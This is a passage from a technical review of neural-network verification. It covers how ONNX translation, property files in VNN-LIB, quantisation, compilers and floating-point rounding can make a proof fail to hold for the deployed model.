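- The 2026 competition included a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, but its two networks use only standard operators that most verifiers support. Import errors seem more likely in rarer ones.

The competition also discards some potentially useful evidence. Tools had to submit each counterexample with the output they expected. For some problems, that output was missing or differed from what ONNX Runtime computed, and the organisers decided to ignore all the submitted outputs. Many of the differences may have been rounding or formatting errors, but an import error would also make a verifier's copy of the network give a different output on the same input. A table of the largest differences would take the organisers very little work.

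ACT does a related check by running the network on sample inputs and testing whether the results fall inside its computed bounds. This can expose errors in the bound computation, but it exposes an import error only if the sample runs use the original file rather than ACT's translation of it.

### Removing a final Softmax

Engineers often change a network before verification because the verifier can't handle some part of it, or because the property language can't express what they want to prove. A common change is to remove the Softmax at the end of a classifier.

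In exact arithmetic, removing the softmax doesn't affect a property about which label scores highest, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. A proof that the predicted label never changes therefore also holds for the original model.

An engineer who removes Softmax has to rewrite any property about the probabilities themselves in terms of the scores. With two classes, "the first probability is at least 0.9" becomes "the first score exceeds the second by at least ln 9", or about 2.2. With three or more classes, the condition involves a sum of exponentials, which a simple comparison of scores can't express.

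Rounding in Softmax can change the predicted label when two scores are nearly equal. If the scores are 0 and 0.000000001, for example, Softmax in 32-bit arithmetic gives 0.5 for both, and a program that chooses the first of equal values will pick the first label even though the second score is larger. Proving that the scores differ by a reasonable margin rules this out.

### Other edits, and whether the proof still covers the original

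The 2026 benchmarks contain a good collection of edits, because their proposers explain how they adapted each problem.

| Benchmark | Edit | Does a proof cover the original? |
|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | Stacks parallel computation paths into one fully connected network | Yes, if the stacking is exact |
| ml4acopf | Adds nodes that measure how far a power-grid prediction breaks physical limits | Yes, if the added nodes are correct |
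| LinearizeNN | Copies the inputs to the output and adds a linear layer | Yes, if the added nodes are correct |
| cGAN | Joins an image generator to a network that estimates distance from the image | Only for the pair together |
| LSNC-ReLU | Replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network | Only with a bound on the approximation error |
| NN4Sys learned index | Trains one large network to replace a tree of smaller ones | No |
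| Yolo | Replaces the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network | No |

These edits are reasonable in a competition, which exists to compare verifiers, but they would be more troubling in a safety case. For example, the original learned index uses one network to choose which other network runs next. Verifiers handled that choice badly or not at all, so the proposers trained a single network to do the same job. A proof about the new network doesn't guarantee anything about the original index, even if the two are similarly accurate.

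The vision transformer benchmark uses fewer layers than usual and replaces layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation computes a mean and spread from each new input, so it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1), ignoring a tiny constant. After training, batch normalisation applies fixed constants instead, which makes it much easier to verify. The networks were trained with this change, so the proofs are about real trained models, but they don't apply to an ordinary vision transformer.

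LinearizeNN and ml4acopf changed the network because VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express their properties, which related outputs to inputs or used sines and cosines. In the toy network, for example, y never exceeds 2x2 + 1 in the region considered earlier. To prove this in a language that only compares outputs with constants, an engineer could carry x2 forward to the end of the graph, compute d = 2x2 + 1 − y there, and ask the verifier to prove d ≥ 0.

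The extra nodes don't change the original calculation of y, so the proof also holds for the original network, provided those nodes are correct. If the engineer carried x1 forward by mistake, d would be −1 at (0, 1), and the verifier would report a violation that doesn't exist. With another property, the same error could hide a real violation. The extra nodes are usually few enough to check by hand.

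Merging several networks into one file creates the same kind of risk. A typical reason to merge them is to check monotonicity, which requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output. This property compares two runs of one network, so users of VNN-LIB 1.0 put two copies of the network in a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues also raise the practical objection that the verifier can't detect that the halves are copies, so it can't reuse results from one half for the other.

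The cGAN benchmark has a different weakness. It tests whether a generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance, but it relies on a second network to estimate the distance shown. If both networks err in the same direction on some pictures, the proof succeeds even though those pictures show the vehicle at the wrong distance.

### Which pixel does a variable refer to?

VNN-LIB 1.0 gives each input and output number its own variable, such as X_0 or Y_3. An image is a three-dimensional array, so users need a convention for which pixel each variable refers to. Demarchi and colleagues allow two notations, one that lists every index separately and one that "unrolls" the array into a single sequence.

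They say that unrolling follows row-major order, which goes through the first row, then the second. The formula they print does the opposite. For this array, the two orders disagree about four of the six numbers:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | a | b | c |
| Row 1 | d | e | f |

In row-major order the sequence is a, b, c, d, e, f, so X_1 is b. The printed formula gives a, d, b, e, c, f, so X_1 is d. The formula is probably a mistake, since most software uses row-major order. But a developer who implemented it literally would attach every property about a multi-dimensional input to the wrong elements.

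The order of values in a colour image can also cause errors. PyTorch normally stores all the red values first, then green, then blue, while TensorFlow normally stores the three colours of each pixel together. X_1 is therefore the red value of the second pixel in PyTorch's order and the green value of the first pixel in TensorFlow's.

If the property file lists all of an image's values in the wrong order, the network's input is effectively noise. An engineer can catch this by running the image at the centre of the region and checking that the network still classifies it correctly. The check is less reliable when the red and blue channels are swapped, because a network may well classify a stop sign correctly in odd colours. It can't catch a property that varies the wrong pixel around a correct central image. That mistake would be easy to make in the VGGNet16 benchmark, which includes properties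 that vary a single pixel among 150,528 input values.

Errors are hard to catch by reading the property file, because even a simple property can take many lines to write. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB 1.0.

### Units and scaling

Networks usually receive scaled inputs. The scaling may be part of the ONNX file or part of the program that calls it, and the property's input bounds have to use the same scale as the file's inputs.

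Suppose a property allows each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by 1/255. If the surrounding program divides pixel values by 0.25 before calling the network, its inputs can change by 4/255. If an engineer writes 1/255 in the property file, a proof would cover only a quarter of the intended change. If the engineer instead writes 4/255 when the ONNX file already does the division, the region is four times too wide. A proof is then harder to obtain but still covers the intended region.

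The ACAS Xu networks are a good example because their inputs have physical units. Their original format, .nnet, is a text file that holds the scaling constants alongside the weights. The competition's ONNX versions expect inputs that somebody has already scaled, as follows:

| Input | Subtract | Divide by | Limit in one property | Scaled limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (feet) | 19,791 | 60,261 | At least 55,947.7 | 0.60 |
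| Angle to intruder (radians) | 0 | 2π | Any | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's heading (radians) | 0 | 2π | Any | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 650 | 1,100 | At least 1,145 | 0.45 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 600 | 1,200 | At most 60 | −0.45 |

The outputs have a scale too. The property in the table limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500, which becomes about 3.99.

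If an engineer put the unscaled distance into the property file, the network would receive 55,947.7 as a scaled value, which corresponds to an intruder about 640,000 miles away, more than twice as far as the Moon. The verifier might well prove the property for such inputs, but the proof would not cover any encounter an aircraft could have.

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the general problem that a system works with objects such as aircraft and distances, but its network works with lists of numbers. Most verifiers deal only with the lists of numbers. CAISAR narrows the gap by letting users write a property in physical units. It then builds a new ONNX network that scales the inputs before the original network runs. The code that does this temporarily holds the outputs in reverse order, and an assertion stops the program if an output ends up with the wrong index. This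 check is useful because swapped outputs rarely cause a crash.

### Order, sign and negation

ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the answer with the highest. If the five scores are 0.3, −0.1, 0, −0.2 and 0.1, it chooses the fourth advisory. An engineer who assumed that the highest score wins would think it had chosen the first, "clear of conflict". If a property forbids that advisory, this mistake makes a safe output look like a violation. It can also hide a real violation, in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

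The order of the outputs also needs a reliable source. Cordeiro and colleagues mention "clear of conflict" last when they describe the five advisories, but it is the first output in the benchmark's files. Their description is correct, but anyone who used it to number the outputs would write a property about a turn when they meant "clear of conflict".

Even a short specification can contain a sign error. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate VNN-LIB with a cruise controller that suggests an acceleration. Their formula allows values from −3 to 1, but their explanation gives the range as −1 to 3. An acceleration of 2 violates the formula but satisfies the explanation, and a verifier has no way to determine which range was intended.

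Negation can also cause errors. Demarchi and colleagues describe a VNN-LIB file as a statement of the allowed inputs and the required outputs, but the competition treats it as a description of a counterexample, so the user has to write the negation of the required outputs. For the cruise controller, that means an acceleration below −3 or above 1. If the user wrote the safe range instead, the verifier would search for a safe output and report it as a violation. Most users would soon notice this on a good network, but on a network whose outputs were never safe, the verifier would find nothing and report that the property holds.

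### Declared shapes and types in VNN-LIB 2.0

Several of these problems come from gaps in VNN-LIB 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. Researchers disagree about what the language allowed. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues say version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Both could be right about different tools, because no grammar defined what a parser had to accept.

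VNN-LIB 1.0 also lacked number types and a formal definition of what a query means, and it allowed a network only one input tensor and one output tensor. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, posted to the field's mailing list in December, and Roy and colleagues published its theory the following May.

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query begins with a version number and then declares each network. The declaration and output condition for the toy network would look like this:

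```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (<= Y[0,0] 0.25))
```

Further assertions would limit both inputs to values between 0 and 1. The last line describes a counterexample, so whoever writes the property still has to negate it by hand.

A type checker compares the declared shapes and number types with the ONNX file. Each reference to a tensor element must include every index, so the file no longer depends on an unrolling order. Numbers of different types can't appear in the same comparison, even where a conversion would be safe. These rules catch some of the mistakes described above, but not all of them:

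| Mistake | Does the type checker catch it? |
|---|---|
| Colours last instead of first in a 224×224 image | Yes, the shapes differ |
| Integers where the network expects 32-bit floating point | Yes |
| Height and width swapped in a square image | No |
| Red and blue swapped | No |
| Feet instead of scaled distance | No |
| ACAS Xu's lowest-score rule reversed | No |
| Property written without negation | No |

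It misses mistakes about what the numbers stand for, which neither the ONNX file nor the query records. Higher-level languages such as CAISAR's can help because they let a user name a quantity once and reuse the definition.

### The explicit "real" type

In VNN-LIB 1.0, users could not specify whether a proof in exact real arithmetic was acceptable for a program that rounds. In version 2.0, they can declare every input and output as `real` instead of, say, `float32`. By doing so, they allow the verifier to ignore rounding and acknowledge that the result may not hold for the running program.

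Roy and colleagues chose this over excluding verifiers that ignore rounding, which would have ruled out many existing tools. It is a good compromise because an assessor who sees `real` in a query knows that somebody still has to account for rounding. However, the label doesn't indicate how large the rounding error might be, and the type checker ignores the number types inside the ONNX file when the query uses `real`. A query about a model with 8-bit integers could therefore pass the check. Its meaning would then depend on how the verifier interprets those integers as real numbers.

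### Several networks in one query

In version 2.0, a query can declare any number of networks, which removes the main reason for merging files. To check monotonicity, a user declares the network twice and marks the second declaration `equal-to` the first. The verifier must receive the same model file for both, and it can share its calculations between them.

Another keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same graph but different weights or number types. Roy and colleagues suggest it for comparing a network with a retrained or quantised version. For example, a verifier could try to prove that the outputs of two versions never differ by more than 0.01 in a given region. Such a proof would be far stronger evidence than a comparison on test images. Fusion changes the graph, so an optimised model would not qualify as isomorphic. The user can still declare the two networks without either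 keyword and would lose only the shortcut.

The standard currently says that a verifier should stop with an error if the models in a query declare different opsets. A team that converts a file from opset 11 to opset 13 therefore can't yet compare the two versions in a single query. The standard's developers are discussing how to relax this rule.

Under the 2023 rules, the variable names in a query had to match the names in the ONNX file. Version 2.0 ignores the names and matches inputs and outputs by their order, so a query still works if a new export renames everything. But if an export swaps two outputs of the same shape and type, the property silently applies to the wrong ones.

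A query about an intermediate value, such as the output of a particular layer, still depends on the tensor's name in the ONNX file. If a fusion deletes that tensor, the verifier reports an error. If the optimiser gives the old name to a new value of the same shape, the query runs but constrains the new value instead.

The competition adopted version 2.0 quickly. In 2026, every benchmark in the regular track provided its properties in both versions, and four benchmarks in the extended track, with a total of 200 problems, used only version 2.0. Most tools could read most of the new files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file contained something they could not read. While benchmarks provide both versions, someone has to make sure that the two files describe the same property. The standard comes with a shared parser and type checker, which should remove many of the old differences between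 tools, although Agate still used its own parser.

### An empty slot for the meaning of ONNX

A VNN-LIB query can't have a precise meaning unless the network does. Roy and colleagues leave the network theory for others to fill in. It lists everything the query language requires from a model format, including the available number types, a way to refer to each node's output, and a function that maps a model to the mathematical function it computes. The researchers checked their definitions for consistency in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs.

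Each opset is meant to have its own network theory because, as the earlier Softmax example shows, the same query text can have different answers under different versions of an operator. The verifier reads the opset from the ONNX file and should apply the corresponding theory.

This design lets ONNX change without requiring a new version of VNN-LIB. But nobody has yet written a complete network theory for any opset, because ONNX has no formal semantics. SONNX could eventually supply one for a subset of operators. Until then, each verifier's own import code determines how it interprets the operators, so two tools that comply fully with VNN-LIB 2.0 can still interpret the same pooling layer differently.

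The query file also doesn't identify the model. It describes only an interface, and the user supplies the ONNX file when starting the verifier. The verifier accepts any file with matching shapes and types, including an outdated export. Roy and colleagues stress that users should record the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions for every verification task, which people sometimes omit. Recording the exact model file is at least as important, since two exports can use the same opset and still compute different functions.

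## Does the deployed build compute what the ONNX file describes?

The deployed build, which computes f_D, has to be fast and fit its chip, so the tools that produce it change how the network does its arithmetic. Most of these changes are deliberate and documented, but they can still alter the network's decisions. The usual acceptance test, which measures accuracy on a set of examples, often doesn't reveal this.

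### Three routes from file to product

| Route | What happens to the ONNX file | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| General runtime, such as ONNX Runtime | The runtime loads it, rewrites the graph and runs it | Merged operators, memory layout, order of additions |
| Vendor compiler, such as TensorRT | A builder turns it into a binary for one type of chip | All of these, plus number formats and the algorithm for each layer |
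| C code generator | The generator writes C code, and an ordinary compiler does the rest | Merged operators, order of additions, library functions such as exp |

The optimiser faults described earlier apply directly to the first route. The runtime may also regroup an image's channels in memory so that the processor can load several at once. This can change the order in which the program adds the values, and so the rounding, even though the values themselves stay the same.

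TensorRT is NVIDIA's compiler for its own graphics processors. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, the builder selects the fastest available kernel (a low-level routine) for each layer on the target chip and saves the result as a file called an engine. It times the candidates to find the fastest. When two kernels take nearly the same time, background noise on the machine can determine which is chosen, and the two may add numbers in different orders. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* therefore warns that repeated builds typically don't return bit-identical results. Two engines built from one ONNX file can compute slightly different functions, so testing one doesn't fully test the other. Engineers can have the builder record its choices in a cache and reuse them in later builds.

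Generated C code is easier to inspect because the source shows the order of every addition, and an ordinary compiler keeps that order unless someone enables options that relax it. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator for aircraft systems that can now spread a network over several processor cores while keeping its running time predictable. ACETONE and onnx2c, which Valot and colleagues used, keep the file's 32-bit numbers. But C code doesn't always follow the graph node by node. The generator in *OpTC* (2024), a toolchain for small microcontrollers, merges activation functions into the preceding layer and can remove nodes such as zero-padding. If it removes a padding node, it has to handle the border elsewhere, and an error there would resemble the pooling mistake described earlier.

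### Fewer bits per number

A model with 32-bit weights may not run in full 32-bit arithmetic. By default, TensorRT allows the chip's fast matrix units to use a format called TF32. NVIDIA's *Accuracy Considerations* describes TF32 as having the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but only 10 fraction bits, compared with 23 in the ordinary format. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring TF32 numbers are about 0.001 apart, some 8,000 times the spacing of ordinary 32-bit numbers.

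The 16-bit format FP16 has the same 10-bit fraction but a much smaller range. Its largest finite value is 65,504, so a layer that sums many values can exceed it and return infinity. BF16, also 16 bits, keeps the wide range but has only 7 bits for the fraction.

Since version 11.0, TensorRT has required an explicit type for every tensor in the model, which leaves less doubt about precision. The TF32 setting is separate because it controls how the chip multiplies 32-bit numbers, not how the model stores them. An engineer therefore still has to check it even if the ONNX file uses float32 throughout.

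### Quantisation to 8-bit integers

Quantisation replaces most of a network's floating-point numbers with small integers, which take less memory and often run faster. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* gives the rule that connects them:

value = scale × (integer − zero point).

Suppose a layer's outputs range from −1 to 1.55 and the integers range from 0 to 255. The scale is then 2.55/255 = 0.01, and the zero point is 100. Scores of 0.514 and 0.506 both become the integer 151, which stands for 0.51, so the integers no longer show which score was higher. A value of 2 is outside the range, so the program clamps it to 1.55.

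In static quantisation, a tool chooses these ranges in advance by running the network on sample inputs, called calibration data. Dynamic quantisation computes the ranges for intermediate values for each input, which takes longer but is usually more accurate. Static ranges are a particular concern for verification because a property covers every input in a region, and some of those inputs may produce values outside the chosen ranges. Clamping these values could cause large errors on inputs that nobody tested.

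The quantised network also needs a description that a verifier can read. ONNX can describe it with extra nodes that convert values to integers and back. If the team verifies the original 32-bit file but ships the quantised network, the proof applies to a different function from the one deployed. Some chip compilers quantise the model themselves, so there may be no ONNX file of the quantised network to verify.

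Even with such a file, a quantised network can give different answers on different processors. On some x86 processors, ONNX Runtime uses an instruction that multiplies two pairs of 8-bit numbers and stores the sum of the products in 16 bits. The largest possible sum, 255 × 127 + 255 × 127 = 64,770, is about twice what a signed 16-bit integer can hold, so the processor clamps it to 32,767. ONNX Runtime's developers say this rarely affects the final result much. Newer x86 processors and Arm processors don't have the problem.

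### Equal accuracy with different decisions

Rane, whose 32-bit results appeared earlier, provides the best measurement of these effects. Rane converted the same five classifiers with four toolchains: ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, and two phone toolchains that don't use ONNX, ExecuTorch and LiteRT. Rane gave every version identical input numbers and compared its top answers with those of the PyTorch original. Rerunning the original or changing its batch size changed no answers, so any difference came from the conversion.

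None of the 34 strict 32-bit conversions changed a decision, including some that ran in ONNX Runtime with its optimiser on. For an image classifier, no changes in 7,854 images means the true rate of changed decisions is probably below 0.04%. TensorRT's default build, which allows TF32, changed between 1 and 9 decisions per image classifier, and its FP16 build changed between 10 and 26.

The 8-bit conversions changed far more. This table shows a selection:

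| Model | Converter | Decisions changed | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime, static | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 |
| MobileNetV3 | ONNX Runtime, static | 26.48% | −13.81 |
| EfficientNet | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

Any accuracy test would catch the last two rows, but the first three would pass most such tests. In the first row, about 320 of the 7,854 decisions changed. The conversion corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 12 images. The other roughly 100 changes replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

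Accuracy is therefore as weak a test of conversion as it was of optimisation, but developers often use it. ONNX Runtime applies an approximation when it merges the attention layers of some language models on graphics processors. Its documentation calls the effect negligible because one model scored 87.05 in one version and 87.03 in the other. The approximation may well be harmless, but those scores don't show how many answers changed.

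Suppose a verifier has proved that the ONNX model gives a certain photograph the same label under small changes. If the quantised build gives that photograph a different label, the proved property doesn't hold for that build, even when the photograph is unchanged.

Rane also built each quantised model twice from separate sets of 256 calibration images. The two ONNX Runtime builds of ResNet-50 disagreed on 3.44% of images, nearly as often as either disagreed with the original. Recalibrating a model therefore produces a new network, and evidence about the old build doesn't automatically apply to it.

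### A probe set of close decisions

Rane proposes testing conversions on inputs for which the original model's top two scores are close. Small changes in the scores can reverse a decision only on such inputs. In one typical case, the PyTorch model gave a photograph a probability of 0.14 of being a golden retriever and 0.12 of being a cocker spaniel, and a LiteRT conversion reversed the order.

The probe set is the 200 images, out of 2,000 from the training data, with the smallest gap between the original model's top two probabilities. An engineer can choose them before converting the model. The rule flags a conversion if any of the 200 decisions changes. It flagged all 40 image-classifier conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test, and raised no false alarms on the exact 32-bit conversions. A random set of 200 images caught 95% of the 40. For the text model, the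 probe set caught all six such conversions and a random set caught four, but six conversions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

This is a quick and sensible test for general numerical drift. It is less suited to catching errors that affect only unusual inputs, such as a branch that froze during export, since all 200 images may miss the branch. Rane had also predicted that small gaps would identify the inputs whose answers changed in every 8-bit conversion. That held for ResNet-50 and DeiT but failed for MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, where conversion also changed many confident answers. For a verified property, engineers should add inputs from the property's own region, because the probe images may all be far from it.

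### One quantised file on several chips

Rane varied the converter, while Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, varied the hardware and kept the quantised ONNX file and its scales fixed. The 32-bit ResNet-50 gave the same top answer for all 1,000 images on every pair of devices compared. The 8-bit version did so only on two Arm processors that ran the same integer kernel. Four other pairs, with different kernels, agreed on 958 to 965 images.

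The difference arises when the program rescales the integer sum and rounds it back to 8 bits. The sum itself is exact, whatever the order of additions. If one kernel gets 100.499 and another gets 100.501, they round to 100 and 101, and later layers can enlarge the gap. Shin tried restricting the scales to powers of two, which had worked between two kernels on a single graphics processor. Between an x86 and an Arm processor, the restriction lowered agreement from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded.

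Shin concludes that two devices give matching answers on every input only if they share an integer kernel. That is a strong rule to draw from five pairs of devices, only one of which shared a kernel, but the explanation is plausible. The rule is a problem for safety systems that run one network on two different chips and compare the answers, because the chips will sometimes give different answers when neither has failed.

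Chips with their own quantisers behaved less predictably:

- Qualcomm's Hexagon processor ignored the scales in the file. The model compiled and ran without any error, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Qualcomm's own quantiser brought it back to 73.5%.
- The compiler for DEEPX's DX-M1 chip rejected the quantised file. Its own quantiser, starting from the 32-bit model, produced a working version.

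The DEEPX refusal is the safer failure because no faulty build can reach a product. Shin also found that when a library file was missing, TensorRT could still be listed as available while the model silently ran on the CPU. A comparison test would then check the wrong build, so engineers should confirm which hardware ran the model.

Quantisers from different vendors can produce different results even when they follow nominally the same recipe. Shin used two toolchains to quantise the image-processing part of DETR, an object detector, and left the rest in 32-bit arithmetic. The detection score fell by 36.9% with ONNX Runtime's quantiser but didn't measurably change with DEEPX's. Shin attributes the difference to how each tool sets its ranges from calibration data, but ruled out other explanations by argument, without a separate experiment.

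### Similar outputs and a failing robot

Small differences can matter more when a network's output affects its next input. Islam (2026), in *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior*, tested SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Islam compared the PyTorch version with an ONNX export in simulation, on two sets of ten tasks with 100 attempts per set.

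| Version | Success on "Spatial" tasks | Success on "Object" tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 70% | 88% |
| ONNX, 16-token instructions | 41% | 89% |
| ONNX, 24-token instructions | 75% | 90% |

An early version of the program that connected the ONNX model to the simulator completed none of the tasks, even though its actions at each step had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with PyTorch's. A similarity of 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so 0.98 allows an angle of about 11 degrees, and the measure ignores differences in size. An engineer could still easily have accepted 0.98 as a match. The errors can build up because each slightly wrong movement puts the arm somewhere new, which changes the next image.

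Islam traced much of the later gap to a fixed input size. The exporter had allowed only 16 tokens (word pieces) for the instruction, which cut off the ends of the instructions in five of the ten Spatial tasks. On those five tasks, the ONNX version succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts, and a new export with room for 24 tokens raised this to 36. All the Object instructions fitted into 16 tokens, so testing only those tasks would not have revealed the problem.

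Islam does not claim a complete explanation. The move from PyTorch to ONNX changed the graph, runtime, kernels and arithmetic at once, and the experiments isolated only the instruction length. With 100 attempts per set, the rates of 75% and 70% are also too uncertain to show that the repaired version matches the original.

Islam also found that files exported with the "INT8" and "FP16" options were byte-for-byte identical and contained ordinary 32-bit numbers, because the exporter had ignored the setting. A team could have verified, tested and documented a model as quantised when it wasn't.

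Object detectors can also magnify small differences, because many rank candidate boxes by score and discard those that overlap a higher-ranked one. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) reports a case in which outputs within 0.00001 of each other led to different final boxes because near-equal scores swapped ranks. A fixed rule for breaking ties removed the disagreement. Li's tests compared ways of running PyTorch and didn't include ONNX, but a deployed ONNX detector that uses the same ranking step has the same weakness.

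### A proof over the real numbers and a program that rounds

Most verifiers prove a property of the network as a function of real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such a proof need not hold for the program that runs. Their simplest example is the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴,

which is 1 for real numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) only every second whole number exists. The program rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back down to 2²⁴, subtracts, and gets 0. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. If a network contained this sum and acted on the result, it could do one thing in the verifier and another in the product.

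More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because it only brings the verifier's result closer to the real-number answer. Many verifiers widen each interval outwards to cover their own rounding, but this isn't enough either. In 32-bit arithmetic, such a verifier encloses 2²⁴ + 1 in the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2. After subtracting 2²⁴ it gets [0, 2], which contains both possible answers, 0 and 1. But if it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets exactly [1, 1], and a product that adds from left to right returns 0, which is outside that interval. The interval is guaranteed to contain the product's answer if the verifier uses the same number format and order of operations as the product, but generally not otherwise.

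Szász and colleagues then built test networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and ran several leading verifiers on them. Every verifier missed this behaviour in at least some of the networks. The result shows what an untrustworthy supplier could hide, but because the networks were built for this purpose, it doesn't measure how often ordinary networks go wrong.

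*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports attacks on a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Rounding made some certificates false for all three ordinary image classifiers tested, but only for input changes of about two millionths or less. At the usual sizes, 0.14 to 0.3, a search found no false certificates among the test images. When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the search found false certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified images of handwritten digits and for 7.9% of those in a harder set. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals.

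Rounding can also produce false alarms. Cordeiro and colleagues note that some counterexamples from verifiers that use real arithmetic, including a few in the verification competition, are not counterexamples when the network runs in floating point.

### Verify the target's arithmetic, or bound the difference

One remedy is to verify the program that will run, with its actual number format and order of operations. Generated C code suits this approach because the source fixes both. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what it can find. In real arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. In 32-bit C code, however, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. For the larger input, adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where neighbouring floating-point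 numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The denominator therefore rounds up by enough to outweigh the increase in x. A correct real-number proof that SoftSign never decreases would not hold for this code.

General-purpose C verifiers aren't ready for whole networks. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers and found that they couldn't reliably check more than a single layer at a time. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the pieces and a wrong one on 3%, so about one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. Functions in C's standard mathematics library, such as exp and tanh, also make verification harder because they may return slightly different values on different systems.

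The other remedy is to keep the real-number proof and bound how far the running program can depart from it. Murray's method calculates a limit on the rounding error for every input in the region, and certifies an input only if its winning score leads by enough to cover that limit as well. The number of certificates lost depends on the network. For handwritten digits, the share of test images both classified correctly and certified fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 36% to 17%, though extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 27.5%. When the deployed program itself used 64-bit arithmetic, the method lost no certificates.

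Murray's theory assumes standard rounding after every operation, and the current certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Murray leaves fused operators and hardware-specific kernels to future work, which excludes most TensorRT engines and vendor chips. For those, a chip maker would have to document its rounding before anyone could calculate a reliable bound. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled integers, as another way to limit rounding error. Shin's results suggest that the specification would have to include the rescaling step, since two chips can compute the same integer sums and still return different answers.

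## How close must two models be for a verdict to carry over?

A proof about the verifier's copy, f_V, can still apply to a deployed build, f_D, that computes slightly different numbers. Whether it does depends on the margin by which the verifier proved the property and on the largest difference between the two functions in the region.

### The transfer condition

Suppose a verifier proves that output c of a classifier exceeds every other output by at least m throughout a region. Suppose also that, at every input in the region, each output of f_D is within δ of the same output of f_V. The score for c in f_D is then at least its score in f_V minus δ, and the score for any other output j is at most its score in f_V plus δ. The gap between them in the deployed build is therefore at least

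(score of c − δ) − (score of j + δ) ≥ m − 2δ.

If m is greater than 2δ, the deployed build gives the proved label throughout the region. For example, with m = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, label c still leads by at least 0.3. With δ = 0.3 the guarantee no longer holds, because scores of 2.0 and 1.5 in the verifier's copy could become 1.7 and 1.8 in the deployed build.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing two outputs, each of which can move by δ. A property that compares one output with a constant loses at most δ of its margin. The proof for the toy network showed that y is at least 0.5, and the property required only 0.25, so the property still holds if y changes by less than 0.25. For a weighted sum of outputs, the margin shrinks by up to δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a property about 3y₁ − 2y₂ loses up to 5δ.

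Bounds on the differences also add up along the translation path. If f_V stays within 0.01 of the ONNX file's function f_O, and f_D stays within 0.04 of f_O, then f_D and f_V differ by at most 0.05. An engineer can therefore bound each step separately and add the results, as long as every bound holds for the whole region.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same condition to verify a large network through a pruned one, from which some weights have been removed. If the two networks' outputs differ by at most τ, a proved gap above 2τ in the pruned network certifies that the original is robust. If the pruned network has an input where the gap is −2τ or lower, the original isn't robust either. Between those limits, the pruned network's result doesn't show whether the original is robust.

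The paper derives τ from the weights, using a bound on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. These bounds multiply across layers, so if each of ten layers can magnify a change fivefold, the bound for the whole network is a factor of nearly 10 million, even if no real input produces a change close to that.

### A verdict without a margin

Verifiers usually report only that no counterexample exists. For a classifier, this means that the gap is above zero, but it could be 0.000000001. The verdict alone therefore guarantees nothing about the deployed build if δ is above zero.

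Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, prove that inputs with arbitrarily small margins exist for essentially every classifier. Their argument can be pictured as gradually darkening a photograph. At full brightness the network is robust around the photograph, so the smallest gap in the photograph's neighbourhood is positive. At some darker setting the network is not robust, and the smallest gap is negative. The smallest gap changes continuously with brightness, so somewhere in between it is positive but arbitrarily small.

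They used this to attack MIPVerify, a verifier that should in principle find a counterexample whenever one exists. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it, found the nearby image with the smallest gap, and changed its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002. They searched separately for each of five methods that PyTorch can use to compute a convolution, because the methods round differently, and found false certificates for all five.

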